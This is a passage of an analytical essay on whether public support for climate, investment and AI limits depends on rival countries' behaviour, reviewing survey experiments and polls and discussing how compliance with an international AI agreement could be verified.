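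Matto Mildenberger, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is also sceptical that reciprocity drives opinion. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, place his *Support for climate unilateralism* (2019) among the works that see little or no role for other countries' behaviour in public attitudes to climate policy. Governments often promise deeper cuts if others cut too. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) found that such promises did not make people abroad want more ambitious policies, based on experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US, China, India and other large emitters. A foreign promise without conditions did raise the cuts people wanted at home, but only slightly and only if it went beyond what they already wanted.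 Most publics preferred their own country to make an unconditional pledge up to the level needed to prevent dangerous warming, and favoured conditions only on cuts beyond that.

A 2019 experiment tested whether public support for climate agreements falls when other countries visibly fail to keep their commitments. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer gave about 3,000 people in each of China and the US different information about coal use at home and abroad, then had them choose five times between two climate agreements. News that British coal use had risen cut the probability of choosing the most popular agreement by 12 points, but that probability stayed above 75%. Americans who heard that China was burning more coal became more eager to include China.

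The experiment shows that bad news about other countries has only a modest effect on which agreement people prefer. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because a forced choice can't detect people who have given up on climate agreements altogether.

Bechtel and colleagues provide the best climate evidence on the other side. In April 2019 they surveyed 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and the UK about a national carbon tax. Some people read that their country would adopt the tax, and others read that "other major economies" would adopt one as well. Among those given no further information, 53% approved of the tax when their country acted alone and 59% when other countries did the same.

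The two camps disagree less than they seem to. By the bounds given earlier, 53% and 59% are compatible with any share of conditional supporters from 6% to 47%. The German Marshall Fund's poll had put the share at 13% in Germany, 17% in the UK and 18% in France, all within that range. The bigger difference is in support for acting alone. In 2009 more than 80% of people in these three countries wanted Europe to do all it could, but ten years later barely half approved of a particular tax. The questions differ in other ways too, but people probably endorse unilateral action in general much more readily than a unilateral policy they can imagine paying for.

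More recent work also links effort abroad to support at home. In a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the US, *They reduce, we reduce* (2025) found more support for domestic climate policy among people who thought other countries were making an effort. This is a correlation, and people who already favor climate policy may be quicker to notice foreign efforts. *Domestic Provision of Global Public Goods* reports that learning of falling emissions abroad increases support for further action at home. Learning of rising emissions does not reliably reduce support, because the reaction depends on the home country's own record and on which other country is involved.

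### Foreign takeovers

The investment experiments concern a company that wants to buy a firm in another country. Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017), in *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, surveyed 2,010 adults in the US and 1,659 in China in February 2015. Each person read about five proposed takeovers of domestic firms by foreign companies and said whether the government should block each one. The descriptions varied several features at random, including whether the foreign company's home country allowed takeovers in the other direction. The table shows how that feature changed the share who wanted to block the deal:

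| Home country's policy on takeovers | US respondents | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Baseline | Baseline |
| A number of restrictions | +11 points | +8 points |
| Absolute prohibition | +16 points | +19 points |
| Treaty allowing takeovers | −1 point | −5 points |

Among Americans, a prohibition had about the same effect as putting the firm in an industry with a high rather than a low risk to national security (17 points). Naming China as the home country, instead of just "a foreign country", added only 6 points. Because the researchers varied the country separately from its policy, the 16-point effect can't just be dislike of China. (They could not get legal approval to ask Chinese respondents about rival countries or national security, so the Chinese version left those features out.)

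The baseline country already had no restrictions, so a treaty had little to add, and its small effect is weak evidence that people punish closed countries but don't reward open ones. A follow-up with 838 Americans in June 2015 was a fairer test. It rated countries' restrictions from 0 to 10, with the US at 3, and asked whether the US should make takeovers by another country's companies easier or harder, with answers scored from 0 (easier) to 1 (harder). The average answer was 0.49 when the other country had always been at 3, like the US, 0.45 when it had always been at 0, and 0.58 when it had always been at 6. In all four of the experiment's comparisons of this kind, people reacted more strongly to the more closed country than to the more open one, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in two.

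On climate, Americans favoured cutting emissions when other countries cut theirs, but did not favour raising them when other countries raised theirs. On investment, they seem to have reacted more to other countries' bad behaviour than to their good behaviour.

### Why the results differ

Support for retaliation depends partly on whom it hurts. Blocking a takeover hurts a company from the offending country, and the respondent gives up nothing obvious. Burning more coal because India burns it harms everyone, including the person who wanted to retaliate. A voter who is angry at a polluter has better options, such as the trade sanctions that 37% to 51% of Tingley and Tomz's respondents chose. Although the investment finding concerns a response on the same issue, it looks more like the climate findings on sanctions than the ones on matching emissions, because in both cases people support a penalty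 aimed at the offender.

Climate policy can also benefit a country that acts alone. Burning less coal makes the air at home cleaner, and Tingley and Tomz suggest that smog is one reason Americans did not want to burn more when other countries did. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer concede that using coal in their experiment might have biased the results against reciprocity. They doubt it, because American and Chinese respondents gave broadly similar answers even though the air is much cleaner in the US. Bernauer and Gampfer used a message that disputed the benefit of acting alone, and it had a clear effect in the US.

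Cost at home also affects support, and high costs in other countries only slightly reduce that effect. In a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the UK and the US, Bechtel and colleagues varied what climate policy would cost households at home and abroad. Very high costs at home reduced the chance that people chose a policy by 25 percentage points when costs abroad were very low, and by 21 points when costs abroad were also very high. People gave some extra support to policies with exactly matching costs, which looks like a concern for fairness.

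The effect of a visible rival on support is harder to judge from the climate studies. Leiserowitz and colleagues named China in their question, and only 9% of Americans made their support depend on what developing countries did. Yet Americans in Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's conjoint experiment cared particularly about China's inclusion. None of these questions described China as a military threat that would gain from American restraint. In Chilton and colleagues' study of foreign takeovers, support for blocking a deal rose by 11 points when the buyer's home country was described as "a security threat to the United States".

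It is also unclear whether people see a partner's refusal as unfair or as making their own effort pointless. Bechtel and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling one group of respondents that most experts expected the carbon tax to avoid most of the economic and environmental damage from climate change, and another group that most expected it to avoid only a little. If partners matter only because they make a policy work, their participation should stop mattering once people know how well the policy will work. Among those told to expect little, support was almost the same with or without partners. But among those told to expect a lot, support rose from 57% without partners to 62% with them. Perhaps people ask whether a burden is fair only when they think the policy is worth having. That would fit both results, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

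The takeover experiments don't show why people care about reciprocity either. Chilton and colleagues acknowledge that people might want to push other countries into opening up, might care about fairness for its own sake, or might be using reciprocity as an easy rule for a question they find hard.

### Do the findings apply to AI?

If one country emits a tonne less carbon dioxide, the climate benefits a little even if no other country follows, although cheaper fossil fuels may lead others to burn more. A pause on training powerful AI may bring no such partial benefit if rivals continue, and the US could also lose its lead.

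This difference greatly weakens the case for expecting 73% to 80% of Americans to support unilateral AI limits. The climate questions that produced those figures concerned a policy with some benefit of its own, and nothing in them suggested that a rival would gain power. The finding that people don't match bad behaviour is also a poor guide to AI. Only 3% wanted to respond to a polluter by using more fossil fuels, which would have gained them very little. Resuming AI training could bring economic and military advantages, so if China broke a treaty, many more people would probably favour it. The argument that acting alone can't work, which lowered US support for climate action by 12 points, may also be more persuasive on AI.

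The US produced only a fifth of carbon emissions, but American companies seem to lead in AI. Dario Amodei implied as much in September 2026 when he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A US pause would stop the most advanced projects, at least until someone else caught up, so in the short run the argument that one country can't solve the problem alone is weaker for the US than for France or Canada. Someone who mainly fears what an American company is about to build would also see a direct benefit in stopping it.

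The investment evidence has the opposite weakness. It involves rivals and unequal rules, as AI does, but respondents were deciding whether to restrict a foreign company, while a binding AI limit restricts companies at home. Dropping that limit because China refuses to join would not punish China, so the 16-point effect is not an estimate of how much support an AI treaty would lose. The effect does suggest that many people object to one-sided rules even when the question doesn't mention any harm from them.

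The findings on extrinsic reciprocity probably apply better to AI. People were more willing to punish a country for breaking a treaty than for breaking a looser promise, and that reaction doesn't seem specific to climate. If it holds for AI, signing a formal treaty would make the public more willing to punish violators. But this finding would not show that public support for the treaty depends on penalties.

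The climate results on acting alone still deserve some weight, because experts and politicians made similar strategic arguments about climate policy. They warned that each country had an incentive to leave emissions cuts to others and that unilateral cuts would damage national industry. Most respondents in the polls wanted their country to act anyway. Many people may think about AI in the same way, as a question of whether their own country behaves responsibly. *They reduce, we reduce* found that the policy views of people who felt personally obliged to fight climate change depended less on what other countries were doing. It is unclear whether many people feel a comparable obligation about AI, a much newer political issue.

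The climate evidence is a reasonable guide to public support for AI rules on domestic harms, because such rules, like cuts in coal use, benefit a country even if others don't act. It is a much worse guide to support for a ban on training large models. Aklin and colleagues found that people preferred unconditional pledges up to a necessary level and conditional pledges beyond it. Attitudes to AI may follow a similar pattern, with people accepting domestic safety standards whatever China does but wanting China to join before they accept a ban on training.

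Bechtel and colleagues' carbon-tax experiment could be adapted to test much of this. A pollster would randomly vary whether China accepts a training ban and whether experts expect the ban to remove most of the danger from advanced AI or very little of it. If China's refusal still reduced support among people told that the ban would remove most of the danger, doubts about effectiveness could not fully explain the drop. To distinguish concern about fairness from fear of losing the lead, the pollster would also have to vary which country refuses.

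## Does support for AI limits depend on what rivals do?

American pollsters have often asked about AI and China together, but they have rarely asked whether people would give up a limit because China refused it. Their questions fall into three kinds that are easy to confuse:

- A unilateral-restraint question asks whether the United States should limit AI while China may carry on.
- A trade-off question forces a choice between two goals, usually safety and staying ahead of China.
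- A mutual-agreement question asks about a limit that China would accept too.

One person's answers to the three can look inconsistent when they aren't. Four voters with settled views might answer like this:

| Voter | Limit AI even if China doesn't? | Safety or staying ahead? | Accept a joint limit with China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a limit whatever China does | Yes | Safety | Yes |
| Wants a limit only if China accepts it | No | Staying ahead | Yes |
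| Wants American rules but no deal with China | Yes | Safety | No |
| Wants to race in any case | No | Staying ahead | No |

Conditional supporters give the same answer to a trade-off question as people who want to race in any case, and the same answer to a mutual-agreement question as people who would accept the limit anyway, so neither question alone can identify them.

### Early experiments on weapons and arms races

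The first experiments on AI and rivals concerned weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, suspected that people's answers depended on what they knew about the circumstances. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked a version of Carpenter's question again and gave some respondents more context. Support for developing the weapons rose when people heard that other countries were developing them. Horowitz said in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people's moral qualms went away once they learned that adversaries already had such programmes.

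Carpenter criticised the survey in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), and Horowitz defended it in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). The dispute also mattered for policy. Campaigners had cited public revulsion as a reason to ban autonomous weapons, so it was important to know whether people's real view was the one they gave without context or with a rival in mind.

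Horowitz's result on reciprocity differs from the climate findings. Hardly any of Tingley and Tomz's respondents wanted to burn more fossil fuel because another country did, but in Horowitz's experiment a rival's weapons programme made Americans more supportive of having their own. This is consistent with people wanting to match a rival when doing so brings a military advantage. However, Horowitz measured support for building a weapon, and someone who wants to match an adversary's programme may still prefer a treaty that ends both. The experiment is evidence that a rival's programme weakens support for unilateral restraint, and it doesn't show how people would react to a joint limit.

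A more recent survey suggests that fear of AI may not help restraint much where weapons are concerned. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. People who thought AI beneficial were more supportive, as one would expect, but so were people who saw greater risks in it. (Perhaps people who believe AI is powerful want their own side to have it. The finding is a correlation, so other explanations are possible.)

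The other early experiment dealt directly with the US and China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told every respondent that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries investing billions in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. One quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

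Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race." The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages." The second statement included common safety standards and joint work between laboratories as examples of cooperation.

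On average, respondents weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. If people had seen the two as alternatives, the correlation should have been strongly negative. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that many respondents did not think the policies excluded each other, and 29% of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with investment.

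That conclusion is probably right, but the near-zero correlation may exaggerate it. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a poll, which adds a positive correlation that can hide a negative one. And 29% is a minority, so most people who favoured cooperation did not endorse more military investment, even if they didn't all reject it.

Only the Musk article made much difference. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. The Hawking article warned of the same war but had no comparable effect, so it is hard to say what in the Musk article persuaded people. With three articles and two statements, the researchers also had six chances to find an effect by luck.

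The experiment does not test whether support depends on reciprocity. Zhang and Dafoe varied the arguments people read about the race, but told every group that China was investing billions. No group read that China had agreed or refused to stop. The pro-investment article may have failed to persuade people partly because they had already read about China's spending in the introduction.

### Restraint while China may continue

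Recent polls find large majorities in favor of restraint by American AI companies when the questions do not mention China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September survey in which Americans chose among four views of what AI companies in the US should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% said they should slow down. In the same survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

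Strictly speaking, the 77% who chose stopping or slowing endorsed unilateral restraint, because the question covered only American companies. But the question didn't say what China would do. Some respondents may have assumed Chinese companies would slow down too, and others probably didn't think about China at all. The safety-standards question does mention a drawback, slower development, but that drawback is mild if no rival pulls ahead.

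America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closest to testing the reciprocity condition. In a survey from July 2024 or earlier, it asked the same people about AI policy before and after raising the prospect of China leading in AI.

| Preferred policy | Before the China prompt | After the China prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development in the US | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
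| Develop AI quickly | 19% | 33% | +14 points |
| Neither answer | 15% | 17% | +2 points |

Assuming no respondents switched towards supporting limits, 16% of respondents stopped supporting them, or about a quarter of the initial supporters. The prospect of a Chinese lead eliminated the clear majority for limits, but they remained ahead by 17 points.

Like any follow-up question, this one could have influenced the answers, and respondents got a fairly heavy hint that China ought to matter. The survey also asked whether Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI was a greater danger to Americans than rapid development at home (43% agreed) and whether respondents trusted the Party to comply with international limits on AI. If those questions came between the two answers, respondents had been thinking about China as a threat before they answered again. No comparison group answered twice without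 the prompt, so nobody knows how many people would have wavered anyway.

More importantly, the prompt described China becoming the world leader in AI, a consequence that opponents of limits predict. A reciprocity question would have described China refusing to accept the same limit. Some people would infer one from the other, but a person could believe that China will refuse and the US will still stay ahead. The 16 points are therefore best read as the effect of fear of falling behind China, mixed with some pressure from the interview.

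74% said they did not trust the Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, and 4% trusted it a great deal. A Chinese signature alone would apparently not satisfy a reciprocity condition for most of these respondents, because they would also need to believe that China would comply.

Most Americans don't believe their country is ahead in AI, although pollsters tend to assume they do. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 18% of men and 7% of women said the US was more advanced than China in AI, while 31% of men and 41% of women said China was. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 17% put the US ahead and a larger share put China ahead. In an earlier survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, compared with 52% for Chinese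 research.

Beliefs about which country leads in AI affect how people interpret questions about losing a lead. A voter who thinks China is already ahead sees no lead to protect, and may find a warning about "falling behind" either pointless or more alarming than the pollster intended. That voter would also expect a unilateral pause to leave the world's most advanced projects running. A survey that tests reciprocity should measure who respondents think is ahead, ideally before any limit is mentioned.

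### Safety against staying ahead

Trade-off questions are more common, and pollsters often present them as proof that voters reject the argument about China. The results depend heavily on how clearly the question states the downsides of caution.

When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in a December 2025 poll to choose between two approaches to AI, about 8 in 10 favoured careful development to manage potential risks to the US, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The sample was random and the margin of error was 3 points, too small to explain a majority this large.

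It is much less clear what those voters were willing to give up. The fast option came with a benefit, staying ahead, but the careful option came with no loss, so a respondent could choose caution and assume the US would remain ahead anyway. The careful option also promised protection from risks to the US, which should appeal to people who worry about national security.

An earlier poll had a similar problem. In June 2024, according to TIME, the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But in the question, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US, so someone who saw China mainly as an enemy had a good reason to choose it.

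The polling company Change Research stated the trade-off more plainly in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding America's lead in AI to China. It does not give the size of the majority, which matters because one effective advertisement could erase a 52% majority but probably not a 70% majority. The word "potentially" also lets people discount the loss.

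The company had asked a related question in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. Majorities in every party group preferred stricter rules. For the 2026 question, where the downside was a Chinese lead, Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Naming China might have reduced Republican support to less than a majority, or Republican opinion might have changed over the year.

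By September 2026, a Politico poll had found that 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but there was no majority on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the lead over other countries first.

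| Poll | Cautious option | What the question said about the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach | The alternative was to be first with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party chose caution |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | The alternative was to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% chose caution, 20% speed |
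| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Stricter rules might give China the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down | Slowing down might mean falling behind | Respondents split |

Support for caution is lower in polls that state its possible downside more explicitly. This pattern is only suggestive, because respondents were not randomly assigned to the different wordings and the polls differ in other ways. For example, "stricter rules" sounds milder than "slowing down". The Politico poll also came out in the month when Amodei and Trump were publicly disagreeing about a slowdown, so some respondents may have been answering as supporters of one side. Quinnipiac's survey later that month still found 77% for stopping or slowing when the question named no rival. The difference between that figure and the Politico result does not measure the effect of falling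 behind, because the two questions differ in too many other ways.

The Politico respondents who took extinction seriously but wouldn't accept falling behind may have had consistent views. Like the government in Katzke and Futerman's example, they may fear a Chinese project more than an American one and still welcome a joint limit. A trade-off poll groups them with people who want to win whatever the risk.

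Ratings of separate goals are even weaker evidence, because people can rate every goal as important. The Associated Press-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 64% agreed that AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) described a similar ranking in a poll for a coalition of artists' organisations. These rankings show which goal more people endorse, but not whether people who endorse both would sacrifice one for the other.

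Many people want both stricter AI rules at home and a lead over China. Voters surveyed by Change Research in March 2025 preferred stricter domestic rules, but also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) found that 75% of respondents were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the US, including 45% who were extremely concerned.

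Others reject the choice. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 Americans in May how important it was to win the AI race. Half said very or somewhat important, but 25% chose the answer that AI is not a race and everyone benefits from technological progress. They couldn't express that view in a two-option question. They seem unlikely to choose speed to beat China, so in a poll like Fox's they probably add to the cautious majority without having a view on what the US should risk.

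### Restraint that both sides accept

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked about an agreement with China in a survey of 750 Republican voters that Morning Consult carried out from 8 to 10 May 2026. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) contains the full wording. The question began by telling people that Trump could sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". The rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that "America, not China, sets the global standard." It then asked whether respondents would support Trump negotiating this kind of agreement:

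| Answer | Share of Republican voters |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 47% |
| Somewhat support | 30% |
| Somewhat oppose | 6% |
| Strongly oppose | 3% |
| Not sure | 14% |

Support of 77% is impressive among Republicans, whose president has argued against slowing AI. But the preamble combines China's acceptance with other appealing features. The negotiator is Trump, whom most Republicans like. The aims include stopping terrorists and keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, which few people would oppose under any arrangement. The preamble also presents the deal as a win for the US, with China submitting to American rules and America setting the standard.

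Even leaving aside the baseline, that last element makes the question a poor test of reciprocity. A reciprocal limit binds both sides, but the preamble includes nothing that American companies would have to stop doing. A voter who cares only about America's position relative to China could support this agreement and oppose a treaty that restricted both countries equally. The preamble also assumes success and omits inspections and penalties, so people who doubted that China would comply had to set that doubt aside or answer "not sure".

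Morning Consult asked only one version of the question, so the 77% can't show how much China's acceptance mattered. Under the bounds given earlier, the share of conditional supporters could be anywhere from zero to 77%.

The rest of the survey gives some reason to doubt that Republicans insist on China's agreement before accepting domestic rules. The same share, 77%, supported a plan Trump was considering for the federal government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, and 85% supported independent third-party audits of advanced AI companies. Neither proposal required anything of China. The comparison is loose because the policies differ and the questions mentioned no downsides, but the results fit the expectation from the climate evidence that people accept safety standards at home whatever other countries do. None of the questions described a ban on training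 larger systems, so the results can't be extended to one.

People who are hostile to China can still support agreements with it. American Compass classified 39% of its respondents as "China Hawks", meaning that they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports to China. Of these, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, while 24% wanted a hard line. But a trade deal offers gains that an AI limit may not. In 2025, the Program for Public Consultation found 74% support for a narrower AI limit, a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its survey also lacked a version of the question in which rivals stayed out.

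A survey by the research organisation RAND approached the subject from another direction, by asking who should be in charge of the most advanced AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Respondents used a ten-point scale to rate the importance of American leadership in AI, their concern about Chinese leadership, and the importance of monitoring the most capable systems:

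| Question | Rated it 10 | Rated it 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it that the US leads the world in AI? | 37% | 72% |
| How concerned would you be if China led? | 38% | 72% |
| How important is it to monitor and oversee the most capable AI? | 48% | 78% |

The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked one of the arrangements, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership, ahead of the US government and private firms. The public's strong concern for national leadership therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it wants national control.

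Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but it could equally express distrust of everyone on the list, which would be a less encouraging sign for an international body. The wording also concerns who would run AI systems rather than who would supervise a limit on them. A multinational partnership need not include China, so a respondent who chose it may have imagined the US working with Britain and Japan to stay ahead of China, which is nearly the opposite of a reciprocal limit.

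The researchers also estimated how each attitude changed the odds of choosing a given overseer over "none of the above", holding the other attitudes, age, sex and income constant. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%, and each extra point on the importance of American leadership raised them by about 18%. People who want the US to lead therefore also tend, to some extent, to trust an international body, though they were more likely to choose every arrangement over "none of the above".

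Concern about Chinese leadership worked differently. Each extra point of concern raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but had no clear effect on choosing a multinational partnership. The estimates imply that each point raised the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about 20%. The people most worried about China lean towards national control, and they are presumably the ones a government would most need to persuade to accept a joint limit.

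Wanting America to lead in AI is also only partly related to fearing that China will lead, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two ratings. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI applications placed more importance on American leadership, but concern about Chinese leadership did not depend on familiarity. Some respondents seem to value American leadership because they think the technology is promising, and others because they distrust China. A joint limit would reassure only the second group, and only if they believed China would comply.

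### The missing test

No American survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether China accepts an AI limit. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country conjoint experiment varied whether a rule was national or international, but not whether a rival had joined. It is therefore untested whether Americans would accept AI limits only if China did, or regardless of what China did.

The indirect evidence suggests that what rivals do has a moderate effect on support. In the New Majority survey, support for limits fell by 16 points when people considered a Chinese lead. In Bernauer and Gampfer's climate experiment, American support for acting alone fell by 12 points after an argument that it couldn't work. Neither drop came close to eliminating support. The drop could well be larger for a ban on training powerful systems, because the polls that found most people willing to risk the American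 lead asked about "rules", "limits" or a "careful approach", which respondents could see as compatible with continued progress.

A pollster could run the missing test by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions of Quinnipiac's question about pace. In the first, a binding agreement would hold Chinese companies to the same course. In the second, China would have refused such an agreement, and the third wouldn't mention China. Comparing answers to the third version with answers to the other two would help show what the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll assumed about China.

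## Does support depend on whether compliance can be checked?

Most respondents in the New Majority survey did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Some of them might still accept a treaty with inspectors, since inspection reduces the need for trust. Others might think that a government willing to cheat would also fool the inspectors. Pollsters asked Americans about a similar problem during the Cold War, but people in both groups could have given the same answers to most of the questions.

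### What a verification question has to specify

If a pollster asks "Would you support the treaty if it could be verified?", respondents have to imagine the inspection system for themselves. One person may think of satellite photographs and another of foreign officials inspecting an American data centre. For the question to be usable, the pollster has to specify what the inspectors check, who they are, how much access they have and how likely they are to catch a violation.

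Real treaties differ widely on these points. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. They looked at six features:

- how many kinds of check the agreement has
- how deep the inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent or come from the other party
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
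- whether countries may use their own satellites and sensors
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest with 59. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran scored 49, and the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on a verification protocol, scored 19. (The exact numbers depend on how much weight each feature gets, which is a matter of judgement.)

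Public support for inspections probably depends a lot on whether the host country can refuse them. Inspections that require the Chinese government's permission would do little to reassure someone who distrusts that government, but a pollster could truthfully describe both these and surprise visits as "international inspections". Support could also depend on who inspects, especially if Chinese officials would be visiting American sites.

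The chance of catching a violation should be measured by a specific point in time. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that verification should give reliable warning early, before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Inspectors who catch nine violations in ten, but only after the forbidden AI system is in use, may do little to reassure a person who fears losing the lead.

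### How countries could check an AI limit

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods and group them by the cooperation they need. A government can study satellite images, electricity use, customs records and financial transactions without the suspected country's consent, and it can encourage whistleblowers. It needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Chips that report their own location or flag forbidden uses would require an agreement that covers the manufacturers.

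Survey respondents are unlikely to know any of this. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) reviewed more than 500 American surveys and found that almost everyone was aware of nuclear issues but very few knew the details. It also concluded that the public could draw quite subtle distinctions on complex foreign policy questions, so a pollster can reasonably describe a check in a sentence and ask respondents to judge it. The three checks below are simple enough for that. They draw on Wasil and colleagues and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which considers how the US and China might monitor each other.

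| Check | Wording a respondent could follow | How a country might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting advanced chips | "Inspectors count the advanced AI chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave." | Smuggle in chips, or use older ones that nobody is tracking |
| Inspecting data centres | "Inspectors visit large data centres to see whether they follow the rules." | Build a data centre underground, or spread the work over many small sites |
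| Reporting large training runs | "Each data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors repeat some of the work to test the record." | Disguise forbidden training as permitted work |

Counting chips is the closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. To repeat part of a data centre's work, inspectors would need a computing facility that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". The data centre would then have to show that its unchecked computing time was too short for a forbidden training run.

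Developers may also learn to train one large system across many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a site with 5,000 chips that could contribute to such a run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small facilities. Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of further research, though they expected physical access to make up for many of the gaps.

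Nobody can give respondents a reliable figure for how many violations inspectors would catch. Pollsters should present any figure as hypothetical and avoid the word "verifiable", which implies that someone has already worked out how to check compliance.

### The nuclear freeze polls of 1982

In the early 1980s, American campaigners called for the US and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. A National Academies history attributes the campaign's rapid spread partly to the proposal's simple, direct language. Polls on the freeze are the best-known example of support for an arms agreement changing with its conditions.

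A CBS News/New York Times poll found that 72% of Americans supported a freeze on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their present levels, but only 30% would support one that allowed the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength (The Christian Science Monitor, *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*, 1982). By the bounds given earlier, between 42% and 70% of Americans would have supported the freeze only without a Soviet advantage. The individual answers are still available to researchers in an archive (CBS News/The New York Times, *CBS News/New York Times National Surveys, 1982*, 2006). If the same people answered both versions, an analyst could count exactly how many switched.

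The drop of 42 points is much larger than the 16 points in the New Majority survey on AI, but it doesn't measure how much people cared about verification. If the Soviets were already ahead, a freeze at present levels could keep them ahead even if they fully complied. Opponents of the freeze made this argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that the Soviet Union already had superior nuclear forces and would have no reason to give them up under a freeze. The 42-point drop is evidence that people cared about relative position. Some respondents may have assumed that any advantage would come from cheating, but the condition as reported did not mention cheating.

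People confused the two conditions at the time. In late October 1982 Andrew Kohut, president of the polling company Gallup, said on American public television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), that 61% of the public would not favour a freeze if the Soviet Union kept a nuclear advantage. Minutes later John Rousselot, a Republican congressman, cited the same figure as the share of Americans who said a freeze must be verifiable and properly monitored.

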